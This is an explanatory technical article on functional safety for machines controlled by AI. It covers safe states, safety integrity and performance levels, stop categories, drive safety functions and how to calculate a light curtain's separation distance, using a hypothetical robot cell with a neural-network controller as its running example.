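# Safe states and minimal risk conditions for physical systems controlled by AI

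## What functional safety is and the terms it uses

A safe state is a condition of a machine in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. For a factory robot, it is usually a standstill. A similar term for automated cars is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that the car reaches when its trip cannot or should not continue. Safety standards require the builder of a machine that can hurt people to define such a condition and provide a way to reach it without relying on a person to react. Engineers developed these rules for machines whose behaviour was programmed line by line. A growing number of machines are now controlled by models trained on data, and it is not obvious that the same rules work for them.

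Functional safety is the discipline behind the rules. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, her lecture notes at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines it as the safety that active systems using electrical, electronic or programmable technology achieve in response to hazardous situations. An active system, such as a sensor that detects a person and cuts the power, has to act at the right moment and can fail to do so, whereas a fence makes a machine safer just by being there.

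### A robot cell as the running example

In a hypothetical factory cell, a robot arm lifts metal castings out of a bin and sets them on a conveyor. Cameras above the bin take pictures, and a neural network trained on many thousands of earlier grasps turns them into motion commands. A steel fence closes the cell on three sides. The fourth side, where a worker wheels in full bins, has a light curtain, which is a row of light beams between two posts. When a hand or a body interrupts a beam, the arm stops.

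In IEC 61508, the general international standard on functional safety, the arm is the equipment under control, meaning the machine, vehicle or plant that creates the hazards. The neural network and the electronics that carry out its commands are the control system of that equipment. Lundteigen stresses that the equipment under control does not include the safety systems, because engineers add those only after assessing how the machine could harm someone without them.

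*IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) reproduces the standard's terms for describing the danger a system poses. Harm is death, injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot arm that moves fast or a gripper that can crush a hand. *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists sudden changes of speed and position as hazards, along with the possibility that an arm standing still is only waiting and will start unexpectedly. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It is not zero, and it can't be calculated, so a regulator, a company or a standards committee has to decide on it.

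The required risk reduction is the difference between the risk of the bare machine and the tolerable risk. The fence provides part of it. For the open side, the designer specifies a safety function, which is an action that achieves or maintains a safe state for one specified hazardous event: *when anything interrupts the light curtain, stop the arm before the person can reach it.* The hardware and software that carry out this function make up the safety-related control system. It runs from the light curtain through a safety controller (a small computer built and certified for such work) to the robot's protective stop input, and on to the circuits that bring the arm to rest. DGUV says every industrial robot must have this input for connecting devices of this kind. Even if the light curtain works perfectly, it protects nobody if the power contactor it is wired to sticks.

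The neural network contributes nothing to this function, so the arm should still stop even if the network produces an absurd command just as the worker leans in.

How much protection the worker gets depends on two things that people easily run together. One is what the function does and how well it does it when nothing breaks. The other is how often it breaks. Fowler, a safety consultant, complains that parts of the transport sector have looked hard at the second and hardly at the first, and he sets the relation out as a small sum:

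actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − loss − corruption

The maximum is the protection a function would provide if it never failed. If an installer mounts the light curtain so close to the arm that a worker's hand arrives before the arm has stopped, the maximum is low, and better electronics will not raise it. Loss is the share of protection missing because the function sometimes does not act when it should. Corruption is the new risk added when the function acts at the wrong time or in the wrong way. For example, if a stop also releases the gripper, a false alarm from the light curtain makes the arm drop a casting on whatever is underneath.

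### Random and systematic failures

Engineers use the term "random hardware failures" for failures that happen as parts wear out, such as a relay contact welding shut, a sensor drifting, or a solder joint cracking. Nobody can tell when a particular relay will fail, but a large population of identical relays fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in calculations.

DGUV's guide shows how to calculate such a rate for the switch on a robot cell's maintenance door. The manufacturer states that 10 per cent of the switches will have failed dangerously after 3 million operations. Someone opens the door once an hour, 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, which makes 4,800 operations a year. The mean time to a dangerous failure is therefore 3,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 4,800) = 6,250 years. ISO 13849, the machinery standard behind the method, allows the designer to claim only 100 years, which seems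 sensibly cautious.

Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design, software, installation or use of the equipment. Examples are the light curtain mounted too close and a line of code that mishandles two alarms arriving in the same millisecond. Such a fault is present in every copy from the first day, rather than developing with age, and it causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Adding a second, identical channel, the standard remedy for random failures, does not help, because both channels contain the same fault and fail together.

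This is why engineers assign probabilities mainly to the random kind. A software fault has no wear-out rate to look up. How often it causes trouble depends on how often its triggering conditions occur, and a designer who knew those conditions would correct the fault instead of estimating its probability. The standards therefore address systematic faults by regulating how people work. Lundteigen describes the aim as keeping the effect of these faults negligible by prescribing methods, reviews, tools and competence, with stricter prescriptions as the stakes rise. For example, IEC 61508 makes no recommendation on automated or systematic checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language at its two lower grades, but highly recommends it at the two upper ones.

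A neural network's errors are systematic. Apart from deliberate randomness and small numerical differences, the same trained weights given the same picture produce the same command on every arm in the factory. If the network mistakes a grey glove for a casting, it will do so again. Developers measure how often the network errs on a sample of its working conditions, but the resulting figure depends on both the network and those conditions. It can change when the lighting changes or a new supplier's castings arrive, even if no part has aged.

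### How dependable a safety function must be

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the most demanding). ISO 13849 uses five performance levels for the same purpose, from PL a to PL e (the most demanding). Each level has a permitted range for the function's likelihood of failure. IEC 61508 has two sets of ranges because the right way to measure that likelihood depends on how often the function has to act.

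A safety function that faces less than one demand a year on average works in low-demand mode. A pressure trip on a chemical reactor, for example, may go years without being needed, and a failure in it can go unnoticed for months. Such functions are therefore measured by their average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, which for the trip is the probability that it won't work when the pressure rises. Lundteigen explains that at a value of 0.005, the function may fail once in 200 demands, so if the pressure rises dangerously once a year, it will go unchecked about once in 200 years. More frequent testing lowers this probability because it finds hidden failures sooner.

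The worker brings bins into the robot cell all day, so if the light curtain fails, the next demand on it will come within the hour, most likely before any inspection. Its safety therefore depends on how often it fails dangerously in the first place. For this reason, functions that face more than one demand a year are measured in dangerous failures per hour. The same measure applies in continuous mode, where the function is part of normal running and its failure creates danger more or less immediately. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, gives the example of a control function that keeps a machine's speed from rising out of control.

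| SIL (IEC 61508) | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | PL (ISO 13849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | no equivalent |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | c (below 3 × 10⁻⁶), b (from 3 × 10⁻⁶) |
| none | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |

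The performance levels match only the hourly column. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the machinery standard covers high-demand and continuous functions and refers designers of low-demand functions to IEC 61508.

Safety functions on industrial robots must usually meet PL d, equivalent to SIL 2, and have an architecture in which no single fault can disable them. DGUV calculates the failure rate for the maintenance door as an example, using the editions of the standards then in force. The door switch contributes 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the robot's own stop function 1 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 2.11 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 540 years of continuous operation, which is well within PL d. A designer would do the same calculation for the light curtain, replacing the switch's failure rate with the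 one given by the curtain's manufacturer.

A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a component, so a "SIL 2 sensor" is only a sensor that is good enough to use in a SIL 2 function. Lundteigen points out that the failure probabilities leave out some types of failure and rest on uncertain data, which is why a SIL also includes requirements for architecture, software and working methods. A function that meets its target for hourly failure probability can still miss its SIL by failing these other requirements.

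### How the standards fit together

IEC 61508, the generic standard, first appeared in 1998, when industry was moving from hardwired relays to programmable controllers and many safety engineers doubted that anyone could trust software with the job. The current edition dates from 2010, and a third is in preparation. Other committees have adapted the standard to particular sectors. Machine builders may choose between two standards. IEC 62061 follows IEC 61508 closely and uses SILs. ISO 13849 has older origins, uses performance levels and limits designers to five standard architectures.

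Road vehicles also have two standards, but these cover different hazards, and a car maker needs both. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. It deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems and has its own grades, ASIL A to D. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's intended performance was not good enough for the situation. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. If an automatic braking system does not brake for a pedestrian because the camera's power supply failed or a programming error discarded the image, the case falls under ISO 26262. If the camera and software worked as designed but the recognition model did not pick out a person pushing a bicycle in heavy rain, it falls under ISO 21448.

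This second kind of hazard is harder to deal with in machines that use trained models. The network that mistakes a glove for a casting has no broken part and no bug in the ordinary sense, so hardware self-tests will pass.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded data or in simulation, rather than from rules that engineers wrote. The training may cover every step from camera image to motor command or only some of them. In cars, trained models commonly recognise other road users and predict where they will go, and in some designs they also choose the car's path. Many walking robots keep their balance with controllers trained in simulation. Robot arms have traditionally used trained models to choose where to grip.

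More recent systems take over a larger part of the task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics, a model that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements for a two-armed robot. A month later, Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 controlling wheeled robots with arms as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms. The homes were not in the training data and, like homes generally, had no safety fences or light curtains.

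The factory cell is an easy case because its protective system is separate from the learned controller and much simpler, so the designer can do the calculations for the protective system without understanding the controller. Some machines are designed without this separation. If the arm and the worker share a workbench, and a trained vision model is relied on to detect the worker's hand, the model becomes part of the safety function, and the failure bands in the table apply to a function that includes it. The designer gets little help from the machinery standard in this case. DGUV notes that the software chapter of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

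## The safe state in IEC 61508 and ISO 13849

When a worker reaches through the light curtain in the robot cell, the arm stops because its designer decided beforehand that a motionless arm is safe enough. Part 4 of IEC 61508 contains the standard's definitions. Its first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where the EUC is the equipment under control, here the arm.

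The definition applies to the arm, not its controller. If the neural network crashes and its computer restarts, the software may be working properly while the arm is still swinging on its last command, in which case the cell is not in a safe state.

Safety, in turn, means freedom from unacceptable risk, so some risk remains even in a safe state. For example, a worker can still walk into a motionless robot arm. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, doubts that this notion of safety makes much sense. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, and Germans kept driving, so they apparently accepted the risk. If tolerable risk is whatever a society accepts, every country's roads are safe, whatever the death toll. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the safe state. Nobody can tell from the definition alone whether a given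 condition of a machine qualifies, so the designer has to show that the risk in that condition stays below the tolerable level.

According to a note to the definition, the equipment under control (EUC) may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on the way from danger to the final one. For example, a chemical reactor might have its feed cut off and then cool down before it is ready to be drained. IEC adds that sometimes "a safe state exists only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled", for a short or an indefinite time. This is true of an aircraft in flight and a robot standing on two legs. Neither the definition nor the note mentions switching anything off.

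### What later editions changed

The 2010 edition, as Fowler quotes it, still defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, but it counts damage to property as harm in itself. The 1998 edition counted such damage only if it led to injury. Ladkin illustrated this gap with an Airbus A340 that ran off the runway at Quito in 2007. The airline had to scrap the aircraft, but by his account nobody was harmed, so under the 1998 definition there was no hazardous event. Under the 2010 definition, a designer who chooses a safe state that wrecks the machine has to count that damage as harm.

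A third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an online catalogue entry, gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1. The list of main changes in IEC's draft of Part 4 (2025) includes new definitions for artificial intelligence but nothing about the safe state.

The editions differ more over the term "fail-safe", which describes a system that stops its function after a fault and stays safe. In 1998 the committee declined to use the concept. It thought fail-safe design was useful for fairly simple devices with known failure modes, but inappropriate for the full range of systems the standard covers. The second edition (2010) allows fail-safe principles if the design also meets the standard's other requirements, and the 2025 draft keeps that wording.

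The original reason for caution applies well to a trained network. An engineer can list the ways a relay fails and design the circuit so that most of those failures stop the arm, but nobody can make such a list for a network that turns camera images into motion commands. This is one more reason to keep the stop function outside the network.

### Safe and dangerous failures

IEC 61508 classifies failures of a safety function's parts by their effect on the safe state. According to the definition reproduced by Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, a safe failure triggers the safety function when it isn't needed, or makes this more likely. Triggering the function puts the equipment into its safe state or keeps it there. A dangerous failure prevents the function from acting when it is needed, or makes it less likely to do so.

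Engineers can classify a failure as safe or dangerous only after they have chosen the safe state. Suppose 80 per cent of a relay's failures leave it open, which cuts the current, and the other 20 per cent weld its contacts together, so the current keeps flowing. If the relay feeds a robot's motors and the safe state is a standstill, 80 per cent of its failures are safe. If the same relay powers a fan that keeps solvent vapour from building up in a paint booth, the safe state is a running fan, and 80 per cent of the failures are dangerous.

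This changes what the designer may build, because IEC 61508 limits the SIL according to the safe failure fraction, which Schneider Electric gives as the rate of safe failures divided by the rate of all failures. (The full formula also credits dangerous failures that a self-test detects, but this example assumes the relay has no self-test.) For simple components in a single channel, a fraction between 60 and 90 per cent permits a safety function up to SIL 2, and a lower fraction permits only SIL 1. The relay can therefore be used up to SIL 2 on the robot but only SIL 1 on the fan, although its dangerous failure rate is within the SIL 3 band in both places, at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on the robot and 8 × 10⁻⁸ on the fan.

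Safe failures can also lead people to disable the protection. If a light curtain stops a robot arm every twenty minutes for no reason, a worker will probably bypass it eventually.

The errors of a trained model that detects hands in a camera image can be sorted the same way. A false detection is a safe error because it stops the arm, while a missed hand is a dangerous error. A developer can lower the detection threshold so that the model reports a hand on weaker evidence, which results in fewer missed hands and more false detections, but this helps only if stopping the arm is safe.

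### Writing the safe state into the specification

The safe state becomes binding in the safety requirements specification, which engineers use to build the safety system and later to check it. According to Fowler's summary of Part 1 of IEC 61508, the specification must cover each safety function and its timing, the equipment's operating modes, the response to abnormal conditions, and how the safety system behaves when it fails. The supporting analysis must cover the transitions between states as well as the states themselves.

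Fowler's example is a pedestrian crossing. A pedestrian presses the button, and after a delay the system signals the traffic to stop. It confirms that the traffic signal is at stop, waits again, and then lets the pedestrians go. The system must never show both "go" signals together, and by default it must let traffic flow until someone asks to cross.

That default would make a poor safe state for some faults. If the controller failed with people halfway across, switching to the default would send cars at them. A designer could instead specify an intermediate state that holds both signals at stop long enough for the slowest pedestrian to finish crossing. Switching off all the lamps would be worse than either, since drivers and pedestrians would have to guess who should go.

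For the open side of the robot cell, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | The moving arm strikes a worker who reaches into the cell |
| Trigger | Anything interrupts a beam of the light curtain |
| Safe state | All joints at rest, brakes closed, gripper still holding its casting |
| Time limit | The arm is at rest before a hand can reach it |
| Operating mode | Automatic operation; a separate entry covers programming by hand |
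| Fault in the safety function | Same safe state, until someone has repaired the fault |
| Restart | Only after a reset from outside the fence and a separate start command |

The safe state row contains more than "the robot stops" because that description would also allow a stop that releases the gripper.

### What ISO 13849 requires after a fault

ISO 13849 also relies on the safe state but gives it less prominence. The 2015 edition of Part 1 does not list the term among its definitions. It defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk, without mentioning a state to reach. The term does appear in the requirements. For example, if the power supply fails or drifts outside its permitted range, the safety-related parts of the control system must still provide the outputs that let the rest of the machine maintain a safe state.

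The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 retains five categories of architecture (B and 1 to 4), which describe how a safety system behaves when one of its own parts fails. Each category limits the performance level a design can reach.

| Category | Main requirement | Effect of a fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Parts suited to the expected stresses | Can disable the safety function | b |
| 1 | As B, with well-tried components and principles | Can disable it, but is less likely to occur | c |
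| 2 | The control system tests the function at suitable intervals | Can disable it between tests; the next test finds the loss | d |
| 3 | No single fault disables the function | The function still works; the system detects some faults, and undetected ones can add up | e |
| 4 | As 3, with detection at or before the next demand where possible | The function still works, even if undetected faults add up | e |

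ISO 13849 does not require a Category B or Category 1 system to respond to a fault. The machine can keep running without protection, and the worker may not learn of the fault until the protection is needed and fails. The standard accepts this only because the parts are reliable and the required performance level is modest.

Category 2 relies on the safe state more than the other categories do. It has a single channel, which separate test equipment checks. If the function needs PL d and a test reveals a fault, the test equipment must initiate a safe state and maintain it until someone clears the fault. Up to PL c, the same applies whenever practicable. Where it isn't, for instance because the contact that should cut the power has welded shut, a warning may be enough.

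As a rule, the tests must outnumber the demands by at least a hundred to one. If a worker interrupts the light curtain ten times an hour, that means 1,000 tests an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Alternatively, the test can run at the moment of demand, provided the system can find the fault and bring the machine to a safe condition before the person reaches the hazard.

Robot safety functions usually need a Category 3 architecture, which generally has two channels, either of which can stop the arm. If one contactor welds shut, the other still opens. Category 4 also protects against a second fault that occurs while the first is still undetected.

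No category protects against the systematic errors of a trained model. If both channels take their signal from a model that fails to detect a hand, both pass on the error.

### Cutting the power, and three cases where it goes wrong

Most safety functions on machines reach the safe state by removing energy. In a de-energise-to-trip design, the machine needs a continuous signal or supply to keep running, and losing it triggers the safe state. A light curtain, for example, sends a steady 24 volts to the safety controller while its beams are clear. A hand in the beams stops the signal, and so does a cut cable, a loose plug or a dead power supply. The design therefore turns the most common wiring faults into safe failures at almost no cost.

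The opposite design, energise-to-trip, needs power to act. A cut cable disables it silently, so the designer has to monitor the cable and provide a backup supply. ISO 13849-2, the companion part on validation, lists de-energisation among the basic safety principles but excludes applications in which the loss of energy would create another hazard, and these are not rare.

Suppose a hoist motor holds an engine block in the air by its own torque. If a safety function cuts the power, the block falls. Even if a brake closes 0.2 seconds later, the block could already have fallen about 20 centimetres and be moving at almost 2 metres per second. The safe state therefore has to be the block at rest with the brake closed.

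Builders usually hold such a brake open with an electromagnet and close it with a spring, so that a power cut applies the brake. De-energise-to-trip works again, because the spring's stored force keeps the brake closed without power. In a planned stop, the motor should carry the load until the brake has closed. Because brakes wear and oil gets onto them, the held block is better treated as an intermediate safe state, with the block on the floor as the final one.

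A difference between the standards' definitions of safe state can hide this problem. Schneider Electric quotes the definition in IEC 61800-5-2, the safety standard for electric drives, which follows the IEC 61508 definition but refers to the drive instead of the whole equipment. A drive that produces no torque may therefore be in the safe state its manufacturer specified while the load is falling.

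Suppose the robot in the cell now uses a vacuum gripper to lift 40-kilogram steel plates. The gripper's suction cups have a total area of 0.02 square metres, and the pressure inside them is 60 kilopascals below that of the surrounding air. The holding force is the pressure difference times the area, or 1,200 newtons, about three times the plate's weight of 390 newtons. If a stop also cuts power to the vacuum pump, air leaks in, and the plate falls once the pressure difference drops below about 20 kilopascals. If leakage halves the difference every 10 seconds, the plate falls after roughly 16 seconds, long enough for a worker to decide that the stopped robot is safe and step closer.

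The safe state here is a motionless arm with the vacuum maintained and nobody underneath. A non-return valve and a vacuum reservoir can extend the 16 seconds to minutes, and a pressure sensor can warn when time is running out. If the pump stays off, someone eventually has to support the plate or set it down. This safe state exists only under continuous control, which the note in IEC 61508 allows for.

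Suppose a pump sends coolant through the jacket of a reactor vessel holding 10 cubic metres of a watery mixture, in which a chemical reaction releases 500 kilowatts of heat. If a safety function stops the pump, the reaction continues and the mixture warms by about 0.7 degrees a minute. With a margin of 20 degrees before the reaction runs away, the operators have less than half an hour, and probably rather less, because most reactions speed up as they warm.

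The safe state must therefore be a running pump and a closed feed valve, until the remaining heat is small enough for the vessel to lose it unaided. A spring can close the valve when power fails, but running the pump for hours requires a second power supply. A contactor that fails open stops the pump, so that failure is now dangerous. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami knocked out most of the backup power, and three reactor cores melted.

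### When two hazards demand opposite states

In each of these cases, removing power deals with one hazard but creates another. Stopping the hoist motor protects a person whose sleeve has caught in the drum, but not a person standing below the load. A machine's safe state can be defined only for a particular hazard, which is why IEC 61508 ties every safety function to a specific hazardous event. Two safety functions can require the same part to do opposite things.

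A designer can sometimes satisfy two conflicting safety requirements. For example, if a machine has a heavy spinning rotor, its door should stay locked after a power cut to keep people out while the rotor runs down. But if a fire starts while someone is inside the enclosure, the door should open. A common solution is a spring that keeps the door locked without power, together with a mechanical release handle on the inside, so that a person inside can get out but people outside can't open the door.

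The gripper in the robot cell has no single safe state. It should open if it has closed on a worker's hand, but stay closed if it is holding a casting above a worker's foot. The best remedy is to remove one of the hazards, for instance by limiting the gripper's force so that it cannot crush a hand, but the gripper may then be too weak to lift the casting. Otherwise, the safety function has to detect what is between the jaws before it can select a state.

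If a trained vision model makes that choice, its developer can no longer make the system safer simply by lowering the detection threshold. If the threshold is too low, the machine will drop castings because the model detects hands that aren't there, and if it is too high, the machine will keep crushing a hand that the model has missed.

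## How machines are stopped and how fast

The safe state of the arm in the robot cell is a standstill with the casting still in the gripper. An arm can come to a standstill in several ways, which differ in where it ends up, whether its motors still have power, and how long it takes. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts them into three stop categories. (They have nothing to do with the architecture categories of ISO 13849, which unluckily share the name.)

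In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately cuts power to its motors. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop, since friction, gravity and any mechanical brakes determine where the movement ends. In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its powered motors to brake, then cuts their power once it is still. A category 2 stop brakes the machine the same way but leaves the power on.

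A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, so it is the right choice when the control electronics may be at fault. According to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of small robot arms, the company's robots stop this way when they exceed a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. However, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit a nearby object, such as a camera post. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path.

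Braking a machine with its motor can stop it faster than cutting power immediately. A heavy saw blade that coasts for 40 seconds after a power cut might stop in 4 seconds if its motor brakes it. For machines that store a lot of energy in moving parts, a category 1 stop, which removes power only after the machine has stopped, is usually both quicker and gentler.

A category 2 stop suits short, frequent interruptions and loads that the motor has to hold. For example, when a worker brings bins to a robot cell all day, an arm that keeps its power can resume after each interruption without releasing its brakes and re-energising its motors. But a fault can make a powered motor start moving again, so the motor has to be monitored while it is stopped.

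### The drive functions behind the stops

Most robot motors get their current from a drive, an electronic unit that controls their speed and torque. IEC 61800-5-2 defines the safety functions that manufacturers build into drives. Its current text, IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2026), is the 2016 edition with one amendment. Five of its functions matter here.

| Function | What the drive does | Stop category | Typical use |
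|---|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Stops supplying the power that produces torque | 0 | Faults in the controls; preventing an unexpected start |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Slows the motor, then applies STO | 1 | Heavy moving parts; arms that must stay on their path |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Slows the motor, then applies a safe operating stop | 2 | Brief interruptions; loads held by the motor |
| Safe operating stop (SOS) | Holds the motor still under power and checks that it stays there | End of a category 2 stop | Loading a machine by hand |
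| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Keeps the motor below a set speed | None; the machine keeps moving | Programming an arm at close range |

Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, matches the first three functions to the stop categories in the same way, but product manuals do not always follow this scheme. For example, Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes the company's category 2 stops as either SS1 or SS2, so a designer should check what a particular robot does instead of relying on the category number.

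Safe torque off (STO) does not by itself make a machine safe, because it cuts the motor's torque without braking it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a page of a drive manual, warns people to keep out of the area until the machine has coasted to a halt. A suspended load needs a mechanical brake, as in the hoist example. STO also leaves dangerous voltages inside the drive, so an electrician still has to switch off and lock the main supply before working on it.

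Safe stop 1 has three versions, which differ in how closely the drive supervises the braking. In one, the safety function controls the rate of deceleration. In another, it monitors the deceleration and applies STO as soon as the motor fails to slow as planned. The simplest version, SS1-t, uses a timer. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* gives the example of a relay that cuts off the torque after a delay, during which the ordinary controls are supposed to stop the motor.

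The timer guarantees only the time at which torque is removed. If the ordinary controls are faulty, the arm could keep moving at full speed, or accelerate, until the timer runs out. A category 1 stop in ABB's IRC5 robot controller removes drive power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, an online copy of the manual on ManualsLib. If such a timer were the only safeguard, a designer would have to allow for a full second of dangerous movement plus braking time. Monitoring the arm as it slows costs more but makes that worst case much shorter.

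During a safe operating stop, the drive tolerates a small movement, perhaps a couple of millimetres at the gripper, and applies safe torque off (STO) as a backup if the motor moves further. If the motor is holding up a load, the brake has to close at the same moment.

Safely limited speed leaves the machine running but makes it easier to avoid and quicker to stop. The reduced-speed limit for industrial robots is 250 mm/s. At that speed, an arm that takes 0.35 seconds to stop moves at most 88 mm while stopping, compared with up to 700 mm at 2 m/s, and has one sixty-fourth of the kinetic energy.

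### Emergency, protective and normal stops

Stop categories describe how a machine stops. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, also distinguishes stops by purpose. The 2025 edition has three kinds, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains their roles.

A protective stop ends the hazardous movements that a particular protective device is meant to control. For example, a light curtain triggers one when a worker reaches into a robot cell. The default requirement for this function is PL d or SIL 2, because it may be the worker's only protection from a moving arm.

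An emergency stop ends all hazardous functions of the machine, and a person triggers it, usually by pressing a red button. Its default requirement is lower, at PL c or SIL 1, because it backs up the other protective measures and cannot replace any of them. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, which may take a second or more, and an arm moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.5 metres in one second.

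According to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, a motor maker's summary of IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, not 2, and must override all other functions in every operating mode. A protective stop can leave the power on if the standstill is monitored. CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European version of the robot standard, matches the protective stop to the operational stop in the EU's Machinery Directive, which keeps the motors energised and therefore needs this monitoring.

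The normal stop is for ordinary occasions such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions notes that it should happen safely, for instance without dropping the load, and that it is required partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. Doing that every evening may wear out the brakes and leave a casting hanging in the gripper overnight.

The 2011 edition required PL d and a Category 3 architecture for robots' safety-related control functions in general. The 2025 edition largely replaces this rule with defaults for individual functions, and a designer can depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed the new edition as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive, so authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

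### The time available

A stop must take effect before the hazardous event it is meant to prevent. In IEC 61508, the time available is the process safety time, which runs from a failure that could cause the event to the moment the event would occur if no safety function acted. Within this time, the safety system has to detect the problem, decide to act and move its valves, contactors or brakes, and the equipment has to respond.

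People tend to forget the last of these. When the coolant pump stopped in the reactor example, the operators had less than half an hour before the reaction ran away. Suppose the safety system detects the loss of flow in 5 seconds, a backup generator takes 30 seconds to start, and a second pump needs another 10 seconds to reach full speed. The pump is at full speed after 45 seconds, but the vessel may keep warming for several minutes until the cold water has removed enough heat, and the safety function is not complete until the temperature stops rising.

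ISO 26262 divides the time in much the same way for road vehicles. The fault-tolerant time interval, which corresponds to the process safety time, is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The fault-handling time interval is the time the vehicle's safety mechanisms need to detect the fault and reach a safe state or an emergency mode of operation. It must be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval.

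Suppose a fault in a car's power steering suddenly pushes the car sideways with an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the edge of the lane is 0.8 metres away. The car crosses the edge after √(2 × 0.8 / 2), or about 0.9 seconds, which is the fault-tolerant time interval. If the electronics detect the wrong torque in 0.06 seconds and remove it in another 0.04, the fault-handling time interval is 0.1 seconds. By then the car has moved only a centimetre and is drifting at 0.2 m/s, so the driver has about four seconds to correct its course. If the electronics had taken 0.8 seconds, they would still have acted within the fault-tolerant time interval, but the car would have been drifting at 1.6 m/s with 16 centimetres left, and no driver could have kept it in the lane. The reaction therefore has to leave enough time for the next step, which here is the driver's correction. Removing the torque would not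 be safe in a car without a driver, because nobody would be there to steer.

These intervals start when a fault occurs. ISO 21448 covers hazards in which nothing has malfunctioned, such as a vision model failing to detect a pedestrian. The time until the collision is just as short, but the car may have no fault signal to react to.

In the robot cell, stopping time runs from the moment a hand crosses the light curtain, even if nothing has failed. The table below gives plausible times for each step and the distance a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers in that time.

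| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the hand and switches its output | 0.02 s | 32 mm |
| The safety controller processes the signal | 0.03 s | 48 mm |
| The robot's stop circuit responds | 0.05 s | 80 mm |
| The arm brakes to a standstill | 0.20 s | 320 mm |
| Allowance for tolerances | 0.05 s | 80 mm |
| **Total** | **0.35 s** | **560 mm** |

Braking the arm takes more than half of the total time. The designer of a robot cell can allow more time for the arm to stop by moving the light curtain further away from it. In a reactor, the chemistry limits the time available, and the designer has to work within that limit.

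### How far away the light curtain has to be

ISO 13855 gives the formula for this distance. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. In its notation, the separation distance is

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the overall system response time, from when the sensor reacts until the machine has achieved the intended risk reduction. ISO points out that the machine can achieve this while parts are still moving, for instance if they are already slow enough to be harmless. D_DS is the distance a hand or body can get past the device before the device reacts. Z covers extra uncertainties, such as measurement errors. The 2010 edition had a single supplement, C, instead of D_DS and Z.

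The standard has two values for K, 2,000 mm/s for hands and arms and 1,600 mm/s for walking. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the designer starts with the higher value, which gives 2,000 mm/s × 0.35 s = 700 mm for the cell. Because this is more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, but the result must not be less than 500 mm. Here it is 1,600 mm/s × 0.35 s = 560 mm before supplements. The reason for the rule is presumably that a hand can move quickly over a short distance, but over a longer one the rest of the body has to move too.

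A light curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick needs a reaching supplement of 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres, because fingers can slip between the beams before the hand interrupts one. If Z is negligible, the curtain has to be at least 688 millimetres from the nearest point the arm can reach, so a designer might reasonably mount it at 700.

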